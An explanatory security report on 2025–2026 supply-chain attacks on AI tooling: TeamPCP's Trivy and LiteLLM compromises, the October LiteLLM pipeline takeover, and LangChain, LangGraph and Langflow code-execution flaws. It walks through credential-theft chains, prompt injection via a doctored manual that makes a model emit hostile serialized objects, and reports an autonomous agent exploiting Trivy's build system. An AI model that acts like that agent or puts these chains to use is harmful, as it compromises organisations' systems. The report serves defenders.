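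In the days after the attack, nobody knew how many machines had installed the malicious versions. Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week, or about four a minute, would mean roughly 160 downloads in 39 minutes. The number of real victims was probably lower, because many of those downloads would have been of older versions and some would have come from mirrors and security scanners. However, a burst of automatic updates could have raised it.

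The stealer sent all the stolen data to a free public service for inspecting web requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 uploads. Several of these could have come from one machine, because the stealer could send another upload each time Python started. It did not retry failed uploads, so it may also have run on machines from which the service captured nothing.

These numbers are small for a package with 192,000 monthly downloads, mainly because the exposure was short. But one upload from any company among the 50 could contain working credentials for its cloud account, build system and published packages.

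### From stolen credentials to control of a server

Technically, the attacker had remote code execution on every affected machine, but the code did one fixed job. Cornelißen notes that analysts found no backdoor and no means of downloading further programs, so the attacker could not send new commands. A stolen credential lets the attacker log in somewhere but does not itself run code, and the consequences depend on what that login allows.

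Some credentials let an attacker do very little. A virtual key for the factory's model gateway would let the attacker send questions to a language model at the company's expense. A read-only certificate for the historian would give access to sensor readings if the attacker could also reach the historian over the network.

Other credentials lead directly to running code. An Azure token with permission to manage virtual machines is an example, because Azure has a feature that lets administrators run scripts on those machines remotely. Suppose the factory hosts its assistant on an Azure virtual machine, and a separate build server installed version 1.26.2 on the evening of the attack. The attacker could then proceed as follows:

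1. The stealer on the build server obtains proof of the build job's identity from GitHub Actions.
2. The attacker exchanges it for an Azure token, which works if the company has told Azure to trust that job.
3. If the job has permission to manage the assistant's virtual machine, the attacker uses the token to run a script there.
4. The script runs next to the historian's certificate, on a machine with an approved connection to the plant.

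The attack works even if the build server has no connection to the plant and the assistant's own server never installs the malicious release. The attacker has to act fairly quickly, because Azure tokens stay valid for up to 24 hours, according to Wiz's analysis. Removing Azure's trust in the build job does not cancel tokens already issued.

Malware in an earlier attack automated this kind of spread. In May 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package on PyPI. VPNCentral's *Microsoft DurableTask Python Package Hit by TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware could move to other machines through AWS Systems Manager, Amazon's tool for running commands on many servers, and through Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines. Both are ordinary administration tools, so malware with the right credentials can use them without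 exploiting a software flaw.

Credentials for publishing packages can spread an attack even further, because they let the thief run code on machines at other companies. StepSecurity found that the durabletask attackers had the package's real publishing credentials. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing Microsoft's build process. The agent-framework stealer collected pip and npm settings files, which can contain the same kind of credential. SafeDep found nothing to connect the two attacks, but a theft like the one in November could supply the credentials for another malicious release.

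## How attackers took over the releases of a trusted package

Malicious releases of LiteLLM, the model gateway in the factory example, appeared on PyPI twice in 2026. In March, attackers stole a publishing credential and used it to upload the releases. In October, an attacker made LiteLLM's own release system build, sign and publish one.

### Who can publish a release

PyPI accepts a new release from anyone who can prove they have permission to publish the project. Large projects usually leave the upload to a build pipeline (CI/CD) on a service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI. The pipeline's jobs run on machines called runners.

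A pipeline can identify itself to PyPI with an API token, which works like a password and stays valid until somebody cancels it. Anyone who copies the token can publish from any computer. The alternative is Trusted Publishing, in which the developers tell PyPI which repository and build job may publish, and PyPI gives that job a short-lived token for each release. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends Trusted Publishing because a thief would have to use a short-lived token immediately.

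An attacker can take over a package's releases by stealing a stored token, getting into an account with permission to publish, or taking control of the pipeline. In the agent-framework attack, the main suspected route was a newly added account. Attackers stole a stored token from LiteLLM in March and took control of its pipeline in October.

### March: a security scanner exposes the token

The March attack started at another project. Trivy is a widely used scanner from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws, and LiteLLM's pipeline ran it as a safety measure. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and LiteLLM's own statements give the following sequence, with times in UTC:

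1. In late February, an intruder exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. SOCRadar attributes this to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw.
2. On 1 March, Aqua replaced the credentials it knew about, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment. At least one still worked, and whoever held it may have been able to read the replacements.
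3. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions, so build jobs that asked for an old version got the new malicious code.
4. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version and ran the malicious copy, which could read LiteLLM's PyPI token.
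5. On 24 March at 10:39, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

A few days later, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained the fourth step in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They said every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and two Docker registries as environment variables. A scanner does not need those credentials, so running it in a separate environment would probably have prevented the theft.

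People running an infected build had little reason to suspect an attack. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) describes a 105-line block of malicious code that searched the runner for secrets and then started the normal Trivy scan, so the job still finished.

The link from Trivy to LiteLLM is well supported but not fully documented. PyPI and the official advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), state that the uploads came after a token was exposed through Trivy. However, CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the record of the build job that leaked the token, or of the login that would tie it to the uploads.

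The attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline and its public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack did not affect people who installed from the source repository or used the official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

### What the March releases did

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server module and ran when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup hook, so any Python program in the environment could trigger the code. In both versions, the code worked in three stages.

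The code began by stealing credentials. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* lists environment variables, SSH keys (which open connections to other servers), cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain the attackers controlled. SOCRadar reports that if the transfer failed, the code created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the data there.

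The malicious code then tried to spread through Kubernetes. A container in a Kubernetes cluster often holds a token for accessing the software that manages the cluster. The code tried to use that token to read the secrets of every application in the cluster and to start a privileged container on each machine, with access to the machine's own files. How far it got would depend on the token's permissions. If the factory ran its assistant in the same cluster as its ordering system, one infected container could expose both.

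Finally, it installed a backdoor, a small program disguised as a system telemetry service that repeatedly checked the attackers' server for more code to run. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not remove the backdoor, because it was a separate file outside the package. CloudSEK cautions that although the code contained these functions, public reports do not show that they all succeeded on every infected machine.

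A programming mistake exposed the attack. The startup hook in version 1.82.8 launched another Python process, which ran the hook again, and so on until the machine crashed. Engineers at FutureSearch traced one such crash to LiteLLM, which had been installed as a transitive dependency of a code editor plugin. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts their discovery at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public warning on GitHub with spam and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it.

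### How long the March releases were available

LiteLLM's notice states that the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report, published on 2 April, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) and SOCRadar were still repeating the 40-minute figure in August.

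PyPI's figure is more reliable because its staff carried out the quarantine and have the records. It also fits the other times better. PyPI received the first report at about 11:58, which was 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and ten minutes after FutureSearch's discovery. If the releases had been available for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have blocked them at about 11:19, before anyone had reported them.

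Because of the longer window, a company that checked only the first 40 minutes of its installation logs could have missed an infection. LiteLLM's advice to check everything installed up to 16:00 covers both windows.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations had not fixed a version and took the newest one. The number of affected companies must be much lower than the number of downloads, since a build system that starts from a clean machine may download the package again on every run. Some of these companies may have received LiteLLM only as a dependency of frameworks such as CrewAI or DSPy.

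### How many organisations were exposed

In August 2026, security companies published estimates based on files TeamPCP had captured. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that its copy of the files came from confidential intelligence sources, not from the organisations named in them. CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2,488 firms* describes a 153 GB archive that another company, Hudson Rock, obtained. For StepSecurity, Kurmi (2026) counted the entries in CloudSEK's published list again in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*.

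| Source | What the analysts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | Organisations potentially exposed, from about 434,000 files | More than 2,500 |
| Hudson Rock, in CyberInsider | Company domains linked to 118,829 build-runner records | 2,488 |
| Kurmi | Organisations in CloudSEK's list | 2,186 |
| SOCRadar | Organisations with individual records | 2,188 |

All four counts probably come from the same collection, since Hudson Rock's archive contained 433,909 files, almost exactly CloudSEK's total. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. The counts seem to differ because each analyst matched files to organisations differently, using clues such as the name of a build server or developers' email domains.

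CloudSEK also says that its totals are not a count of victims, whereas Kurmi describes all 78,330 secrets as stolen. Individual entries support CloudSEK's caution. Volkswagen has 2,242 build runs in the data but no secrets, and another entry has 3,459 secrets in six files, which could be a few very long lists of settings. The energy company Fortum and the industrial manufacturer Siemens also appear because analysts traced captured files to their build systems, but this is not evidence that anyone reached a plant.

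Most of this exposure came from the earlier attack on Trivy, although headlines attributed it to a LiteLLM breach at 2,500 companies. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations, or 95%, were in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record is from 18:05 on 19 March, 18 minutes after TeamPCP published the malicious version of Trivy.

That leaves 103 organisations that could be in the data because of LiteLLM, though some may be there because of Trivy. The malicious LiteLLM could still have affected more than 103 organisations. The files come mostly from build systems, so they may leave out laptops and production servers, and organisations already exposed through Trivy could also have installed the malicious LiteLLM.

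### The rest of the TeamPCP campaign

TeamPCP used the credentials it stole in each attack to carry out the next. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes how the group puts malware in a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of users who write other tools, and publishes malicious versions of those tools too.

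According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign spread in March from Trivy to packages on npm and then to KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx. It then reached LiteLLM and, three days later, Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. The malicious releases of mistralai and durabletask in May were part of the same campaign. Security scanners are useful targets for such a campaign because they often run in pipelines that also hold publishing credentials.

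Criminals have used some of the stolen credentials. Trend Micro reports that on 15 April a ransomware group called Vect began naming victims, with data believed to have been obtained using credentials that TeamPCP had stolen. The EU institutions' security team assessed with high confidence that intruders used the Trivy attack to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data.

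Australian police charged two men in August with a combined 14 offences, alleging that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

### October: an old key opens the release pipeline

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after the March attack. The new pipeline had separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, and it signed Docker images so users could check where they came from. It produced its first release, version 1.83.0, on 30 March. LiteLLM also adopted Trusted Publishing, so the pipeline no longer needed a long-lived PyPI token.

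*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of the October attack. It starts on 27 May, when somebody at the company committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

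On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the platform. The platform had a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes there. A token with narrow permissions would have been enough, but this one belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could make sensitive changes without a second proof of identity.

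The attacker then added build jobs to internal repositories solely to send out any secrets the jobs could read. The attacker obtained two engineers' GitHub tokens this way and could now act under three identities.

The release pipeline had its own repository, with strict rules on who could approve changes. The attacker proposed a change that would make the pipeline take its code from a malicious repository, but could not get it approved. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules and made the change. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

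That last step was easier than usual because LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules earlier that week. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office has to approve it. Because the company wanted to publish more often, it had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker had three identities, so they could do both.

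Jensen and Wang argue that the normal device rule might not have helped, because an owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. This seems right, since the attacker had just used that token to switch off other restrictions. Jensen and Wang also believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. If the rule had been kept, the attacker would have had to make one more conspicuous change, which somebody might have noticed. But switching off the repository's restrictions was also conspicuous, and it did not lead anyone to stop the release.

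Some early reports give a different origin for the owner's token. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), for example, repeats LiteLLM's initial belief that the token came from the logs of an internal installation exposed to the internet. LiteLLM has since called parts of its early updates inaccurate or incomplete and refers readers to Jensen and Wang's account.

### What version 1.107.0 did

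Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20, about 50 minutes longer, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry. Staff in California had learned of the attack shortly before 6 a.m. local time.

The images were a risk even to companies that had not asked for the new version. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the Docker labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images. A label can be moved from one image to another, so if the factory's server was set to fetch "main-stable" at every restart, a restart during those two and a half hours would have installed the malicious gateway.

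The compromised LiteLLM release installed two startup hooks on the machine. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that one ran a credential stealer and the other started a backdoor in the background. The stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, build secrets, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. It also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

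Every hour, the backdoor read a server address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran code from that server. The attacker could therefore move to a new server by editing one file. If a company replaced its keys before removing the backdoor, the stealer could take the new keys within the hour. PyTorchKR advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to install a clean version.

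Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because no public commit contained the hostile files, but Singh found other signs that something was wrong. The source code labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub listed its version as 1.108.0, and the build settings in the PyPI source distribution had an extra line referring to a missing folder. Checking the signature would not have exposed the attack, because the official pipeline had signed the release.

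*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. That is about 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users pinned their versions after the first attack, or because Wiz and PyPI count downloads differently. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in through the release.

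### Why the rebuilt release process did not prevent the second attack

LiteLLM's changes after the March attack stopped a compromised scanner from reading a PyPI token from a shared environment, which is how that attack had worked. But the October attacker did not need to steal a token, because the pipeline was already authorised to publish. Under Trusted Publishing, whoever controls the repository and its approval rules, rather than whoever holds a token, decides who may publish. A GitHub organisation owner can change both the repository and the rules.

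LiteLLM's first notice in October said the attacker had to "compromise multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's later account suggests that these controls were not very independent. The owner's token gave access to the engineers' tokens and could also be used to switch off the restrictions on the release repository. Requiring two people to approve a release protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but gives little protection when one stolen credential gives access to several identities.

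The new process made the attack harder. In March, the attackers only had to upload two files with a stolen token. In October, the attacker had to collect several identities, failed to get a change approved, and had to disable restrictions, which left a record. An alert when the restrictions were disabled, with someone ready to act on it, might have stopped the release.

The changes also did not protect every group of users. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe to install in March, but in October the same pipeline produced both the malicious package and the malicious image. The October attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry, or servers that were set to an exact earlier version and that nobody updated during the attack.

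Both attacks depended on a leak that somebody had already found. Aqua knew in March that an intruder had taken Trivy's credentials, and LiteLLM's staff knew in May that the master key had been public. Each company dealt with part of the leak but left a credential working. A list of exposed keys is therefore not much use until someone has checked that each key no longer works.

Since mid-November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key, which leaves one fewer secret to steal. But an attacker who controlled the pipeline could probably still get a valid signature.

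### Why attackers want a gateway's keys

A model gateway is worth attacking because it holds the keys to a company's accounts with all its model providers. PyTorchKR notes that a break-in at one LiteLLM server can expose all those accounts.

Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account at the owner's expense. The attacker also searched LiteLLM's own systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

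For the factory, the most likely result would be a large bill from a model provider. But the October backdoor would also let the attacker run code on a server that holds the historian's certificate, and an attacker with no interest in industrial equipment could sell that access. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the TeamPCP attacks. The factory would therefore have to replace the historian's certificate as well as the model keys.

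## Flaws in orchestration frameworks that let data run as code

An attacker can also run code on the factory's server without tampering with any package. Genuine releases of LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow have contained flaws that let ordinary data, such as a chat message or a saved conversation, run as code or expose secrets.

These flaws all arise from how orchestration frameworks handle text. A framework rebuilds program objects from saved text, turns a model's reply into a database query, and in some products runs Python that a user has typed into a web page. Some of that text comes from people the developer has no reason to trust. If the framework doesn't separate their text from the developer's, those people can decide what it builds or runs.

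Language models make it harder to separate instructions from data, because they receive both as one stream of text. A sentence hidden in an equipment manual can therefore act as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. An attacker who gets a doctored manual into the factory's document collection can influence the model's replies without logging in to anything. Prompt injection by itself only changes what the model writes, but it can cause code to run if the framework then treats the model's text as an object or a program.

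### How outside data passed for LangChain objects

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects. To store an object, the program converts it to text, which is called serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the object from the text. LangChain does both when, for example, an application keeps a chat history or streams its progress to a web page.

LangChain writes its objects as Python dictionaries, which are sets of values labelled by keys, and marks each one with the reserved key "lc". When LangChain reads back a dictionary with that key, it creates the object the dictionary describes. It leaves other dictionaries as plain data.

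But an outsider's dictionary can also have an "lc" key. LangChain should have escaped such dictionaries when it wrote them out, marking them so that they would be read back as plain data. The two functions that write objects out did not do this, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-68664, according to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026).

Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, says it had existed for two and a half years. LangChain had about 98 million downloads in the month before the disclosure, so many people could have found it. The researcher says it went unnoticed because missing code is harder to spot than wrong code, especially for someone checking the function that reads objects rather than the one that writes them.

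In the factory, an attack could go like this:

1. An attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's manual, and the loader adds the manual to the vector database.
2. An engineer asks about pump 12, and the framework sends the doctored passage to the model.
3. The model follows the instruction. Its reply includes a dictionary with an "lc" key, in one of the extra data fields that accompany the answer.
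4. LangChain writes out the reply to save it, then reads it back.
5. LangChain creates the object that the attacker described.

LangChain says in its advisory that model replies are the most common route for this attack. It must be judging from how applications work, because Geordie's *LangChain Serialization Injection Enables Secret Extraction* recorded no real attacks at the time of disclosure.

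The advisory lists 12 ways an application could be vulnerable, including using a chat history component, some caches or version 1 of LangChain's event streaming. Several of these features call the faulty functions internally, so a developer could be using those functions without knowing it.

### What leaked, and when code could run

An "lc" dictionary can refer to a secret by the name of an environment variable. LangChain can then fill in the variable's value, which it did by default before the fix. The factory's environment variables might include the framework's key for the model gateway and its login for the vector database. The historian's certificate is more likely to be stored in a file, which this flaw would not directly expose.

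The attacker still has to get the secret out of the server. This is easy if the application displays the rebuilt data or adds it to the conversation, where the model can repeat it. Cyata also found a method that works even if the attacker never sees a reply. When LangChain creates its connector to Bedrock, Amazon's model service, the connector can immediately make a web request. The attacker could choose the address and include a secret in the request. A firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing connections would stop this method but not the first.

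Running code was harder because LangChain only creates objects from a list of approved classes, and most of them do nothing harmful when created. One approved class was a prompt template that could use Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code. The code runs only when the template is rendered (its blanks are filled in). Cyata could not trigger rendering through LangChain's reading function alone, although it suspected a way might exist. Otherwise, the application would have to render the attacker's template later, as part of its normal work.

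Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* omits this condition and states that the flaw lets remote attackers run code. Cyata's account is better evidence because its researcher looked for a way to run code and found no direct one.

### Why the severity ratings differ

LangChain's advisory and Red Hat give the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives it 8.2. The ratings differ only in "scope", which is whether the damage can reach systems beyond the vulnerable software's control.

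CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is, here 3.887, to a number for its impact, and rounds the result up to the next tenth. NVD considers the scope unchanged, so the impact is 4.217:

4.217 + 3.887 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2

If the scope is changed, the impact rises to 4.717 and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which rounds up to 9.3

The higher score seems more suitable for the factory, because a stolen gateway key works on a separate system. But both scores are based on a high loss of confidentiality, a small effect on data integrity and no effect on availability, which fits theft of secrets rather than control of the server. An attacker who can run any code could usually change data and stop the service too, which is why several of the Langflow flaws score 9.8 even with scope unchanged. Red Hat's score therefore fits Cyata's account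 better than it fits Red Hat's own description.

### What the fix changed, and what it missed

LangChain published the fix in December 2025, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package. The writing functions now escape dictionaries from outside sources that contain an "lc" key. By default, the reading functions now accept a shorter list of classes, no longer fill in secrets from environment variables, and reject Jinja2 templates. Developers can override each of these defaults if their application needs the old behaviour.

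The stricter defaults could limit the damage if somebody found another way past the escaping, but they did not apply everywhere. In May 2026, LangChain disclosed CVE-2026-44843, which affects older features that set their own, much broader list of classes when they read data back. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) names the chat history component and two streaming functions, all of them among the 12 in December. The same update closed a gap that let some hostile dictionaries avoid the new escaping.

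An application is vulnerable to CVE-2026-44843 only if it meets four conditions:

- It accepts structured data, such as JSON, from people it should not trust.
- It passes that data to LangChain without forcing it into a fixed, harmless form.
- The attacker's dictionaries survive in the inputs or outputs that LangChain records.
- It uses one of the older features, which later reads those records back.

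An assistant that reduces every question to plain text before passing it on probably fails the second condition, so this is a cheap precaution.

The most likely harm is a false chat history. An attacker could insert a message that looks like an earlier answer from the assistant, and the model would use it in later answers. In the factory, this could lead the assistant to give bad advice about pump 12, though a person would still have to act on it. An attacker could also steal credentials, but the flaw does not let them create arbitrary Python objects. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44843 langchain* (2026) accordingly classes it as a risk to confidentiality and data integrity. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), the official record, CISA noted no known exploitation as of 27 May.

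Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the fix. LangChain is also retiring the three older features, so developers who still use them will eventually have to rewrite part of their applications.

### LangGraph's saved state and caches

LangGraph, from the same company as LangChain, is designed for agents that work in several steps. It can save an agent's current state as a checkpoint so that a conversation can continue after a restart. Malicious data in a checkpoint can stay inactive for weeks and then run as code when somebody reopens the conversation.

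CVE-2025-64439 was a flaw in how LangGraph loaded saved checkpoints. LangGraph normally saved them in a compact format called msgpack, but if the data contained certain invalid characters, msgpack failed and LangGraph used a JSON format instead. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), the code that read this JSON format would call any Python function named in the saved data. Unlike LangChain's reader, it did not even have a list of approved classes.

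An attacker could exploit the flaw without access to the checkpoint database by getting a hostile dictionary into the agent's state and making msgpack fail. In some applications, an ordinary user could do both. The advisory's severity score of 7.4 is based on an attacker with a low-privilege account. An assistant that stores each question as plain text gives an attacker less opportunity, although the arguments a model supplies when it calls a tool are structured data and might also carry the hostile dictionary. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed the flaw by adding a list of approved classes and no longer saving in the JSON format.

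CVE-2026-27794 affects LangGraph's cache, which stores the results of earlier steps so that the agent does not have to repeat them. The cache's fallback format was pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle data can include instructions to call functions, so loading hostile pickle data can run an attacker's code. According to OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), caching is off by default and the attacker must already be able to write to the cache.

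Sources disagree about how demanding that last requirement is. The advisory gives the flaw a score of 6.6, assuming the attacker has high privileges. Zero Day Initiative's *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from the team that found the flaw, gives it 8.1, assuming the attacker has none. Either score can be right, depending on how the cache is set up. Many applications use Redis, a fast database that often serves several programs at once. If the factory's Redis server has no password, anyone who can reach it over the network can write to it. If it has a password but the ordering system also has access, an attacker who breaks into the ordering system could use the cache to run code on the assistant's server, which holds the historian's certificate.

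Version 4.0 of the checkpoint package turned the pickle fallback off by default. A factory that had moved to version 3.0 because of the first flaw would have needed another update to be safe from the second.

### Langflow runs its users' code by design

LangChain and LangGraph are libraries that developers build into their own programs. Langflow, now an IBM product, is a complete server with a web interface. Users create an application, called a flow, by connecting blocks in a diagram. Each block is a piece of Python, and users can write their own. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* states that a built-in AI assistant can also generate blocks.

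An attacker therefore does not need a deserialization exploit to run code in Langflow. Security depends on who can submit code and what the server's account is allowed to do.

Langflow has an endpoint, a web address for requests from other programs, that checked whether the code in a block was valid by running it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) explains that before version 1.3.0 this endpoint accepted requests without a login. On 5 May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used.

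Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) describes how, even with a login required, the same endpoint still ran code from any logged-in user up to version 1.10.0. When Langflow's "auto-login" setting was on, anyone could request an administrator's token from another endpoint and use it to submit code to this one.

This combination is tracked as CVE-2026-9198. SecurityWeek quotes IBM's explanation and reports that all default installations were vulnerable. IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1, released on 17 July 2026. Someone published a working demonstration about a week later, and CISA listed the flaw on 4 August.

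### The attack within 20 hours

Langflow users can make a flow public so that visitors can run it without an account. The visitor's request goes to a "public build" endpoint, which should run only the flow that the owner saved. Because of a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-33017, the request could include a replacement flow containing the visitor's own Python code, and Langflow ran that code without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what code can do).

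Langflow's developers published their advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. The security company Sysdig then set up honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, running vulnerable copies of Langflow. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack to 16:04 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory.

Sysdig found no public exploit code at that point. Attackers apparently wrote their own using the advisory, which named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how code could get in.

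The first attackers only ran a command that showed which account Langflow was using, and sent the output to a server they could check. This confirmed that the decoy was vulnerable. Theft started at 20:55, nearly 25 hours after the advisory, when an attacker copied the decoy's environment variables. The attacker also searched for databases and settings files.

There were probably few attackers. Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four of the addresses sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two operators. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress their speed, but its decoys were not running when the advisory appeared, so they could have missed an earlier attack elsewhere.

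CISA listed the flaw on 25 March, a week after the first recorded attack, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) gives the first safe version as 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory. Anyone waiting for that version would have had to protect the server another way, such as by blocking access to the endpoint.

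### Repairs that left a way in

The public build endpoint was vulnerable again by July. The repair had added a denylist of blocks that a public flow may not contain because they can run code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) reports that the list omitted several AI agent blocks that can also run code. A denylist must include every dangerous block, including any that developers add later. An allowlist, like the one in LangGraph's checkpoint fix, is safer because it rejects anything not listed.

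Administrators can also turn off custom blocks altogether. This should help a factory whose engineers only use finished flows, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* explains that a logged-in user could bypass the setting. One block that runs Python functions lacked the check that the other code-running blocks had, and the user could send code to it through another block.

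Auto-login also needed another fix. On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed two flaws, both scored 9.8, that attackers can exploit without an account. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the first, CVE-2026-93680, exists because earlier fixes shortened the life of the administrator's token but still let anyone obtain it. The second, CVE-2026-110186, lets an attacker run code. Version 1.13.0 fixes both, according to *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026).

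Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Langflow: Lücken ohne Login* that the flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that IBM offers no workaround. By 3 November, nobody had reported attacks using them. A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, could exploit the login flaw to list a server's tools but did not run code.

IBM's October bulletin also covers CVE-2026-110193, which links an AI model more directly to running code. A user with few privileges could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write a block containing operating-system commands and submit it to the server. The published description involves a logged-in attacker, not an instruction hidden in a document. But because the assistant can both write and submit code, few barriers would remain if someone found a way to plant the request.

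### Which flaws attackers have used

*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by mid-August 2026. Only one of them was known to be under attack before 2026. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported another exploited flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets an attacker without an account run Python code.

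CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws in late August. Its list of flaws that attackers have used is reliable but incomplete. Reiter and colleagues, of the security company VulnCheck, saw attackers break into their decoys through CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, neither of which was in the catalogue when they wrote.

The table separates the main flaws by the evidence of real attacks.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Evidence of attacks |
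|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Influence over data that the application saves and reads back | None reported at disclosure |
| LangChain, CVE-2026-44843 | An application that accepts structured data | None known on 27 May 2026 |
| LangGraph, CVE-2025-64439 | A way to get structured data into a checkpoint | Demonstration in the advisory |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-27794 | Write access to the cache | None described in the advisories |
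| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Network access to the server | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Network access to the server | In CISA's catalogue since 25 March 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Network access, with auto-login on | In CISA's catalogue since 4 August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | Network access to the server | Attacks reported on 1 September 2026 |
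| Langflow, CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Network access to the server | None reported by 3 November 2026 |

All the flaws with reported attacks are in Langflow, partly because every Langflow server has the same endpoints, so an attacker can write one program and try it on thousands of addresses. The interface of an application built with LangChain depends on its developer, so an attacker has to study each application first.

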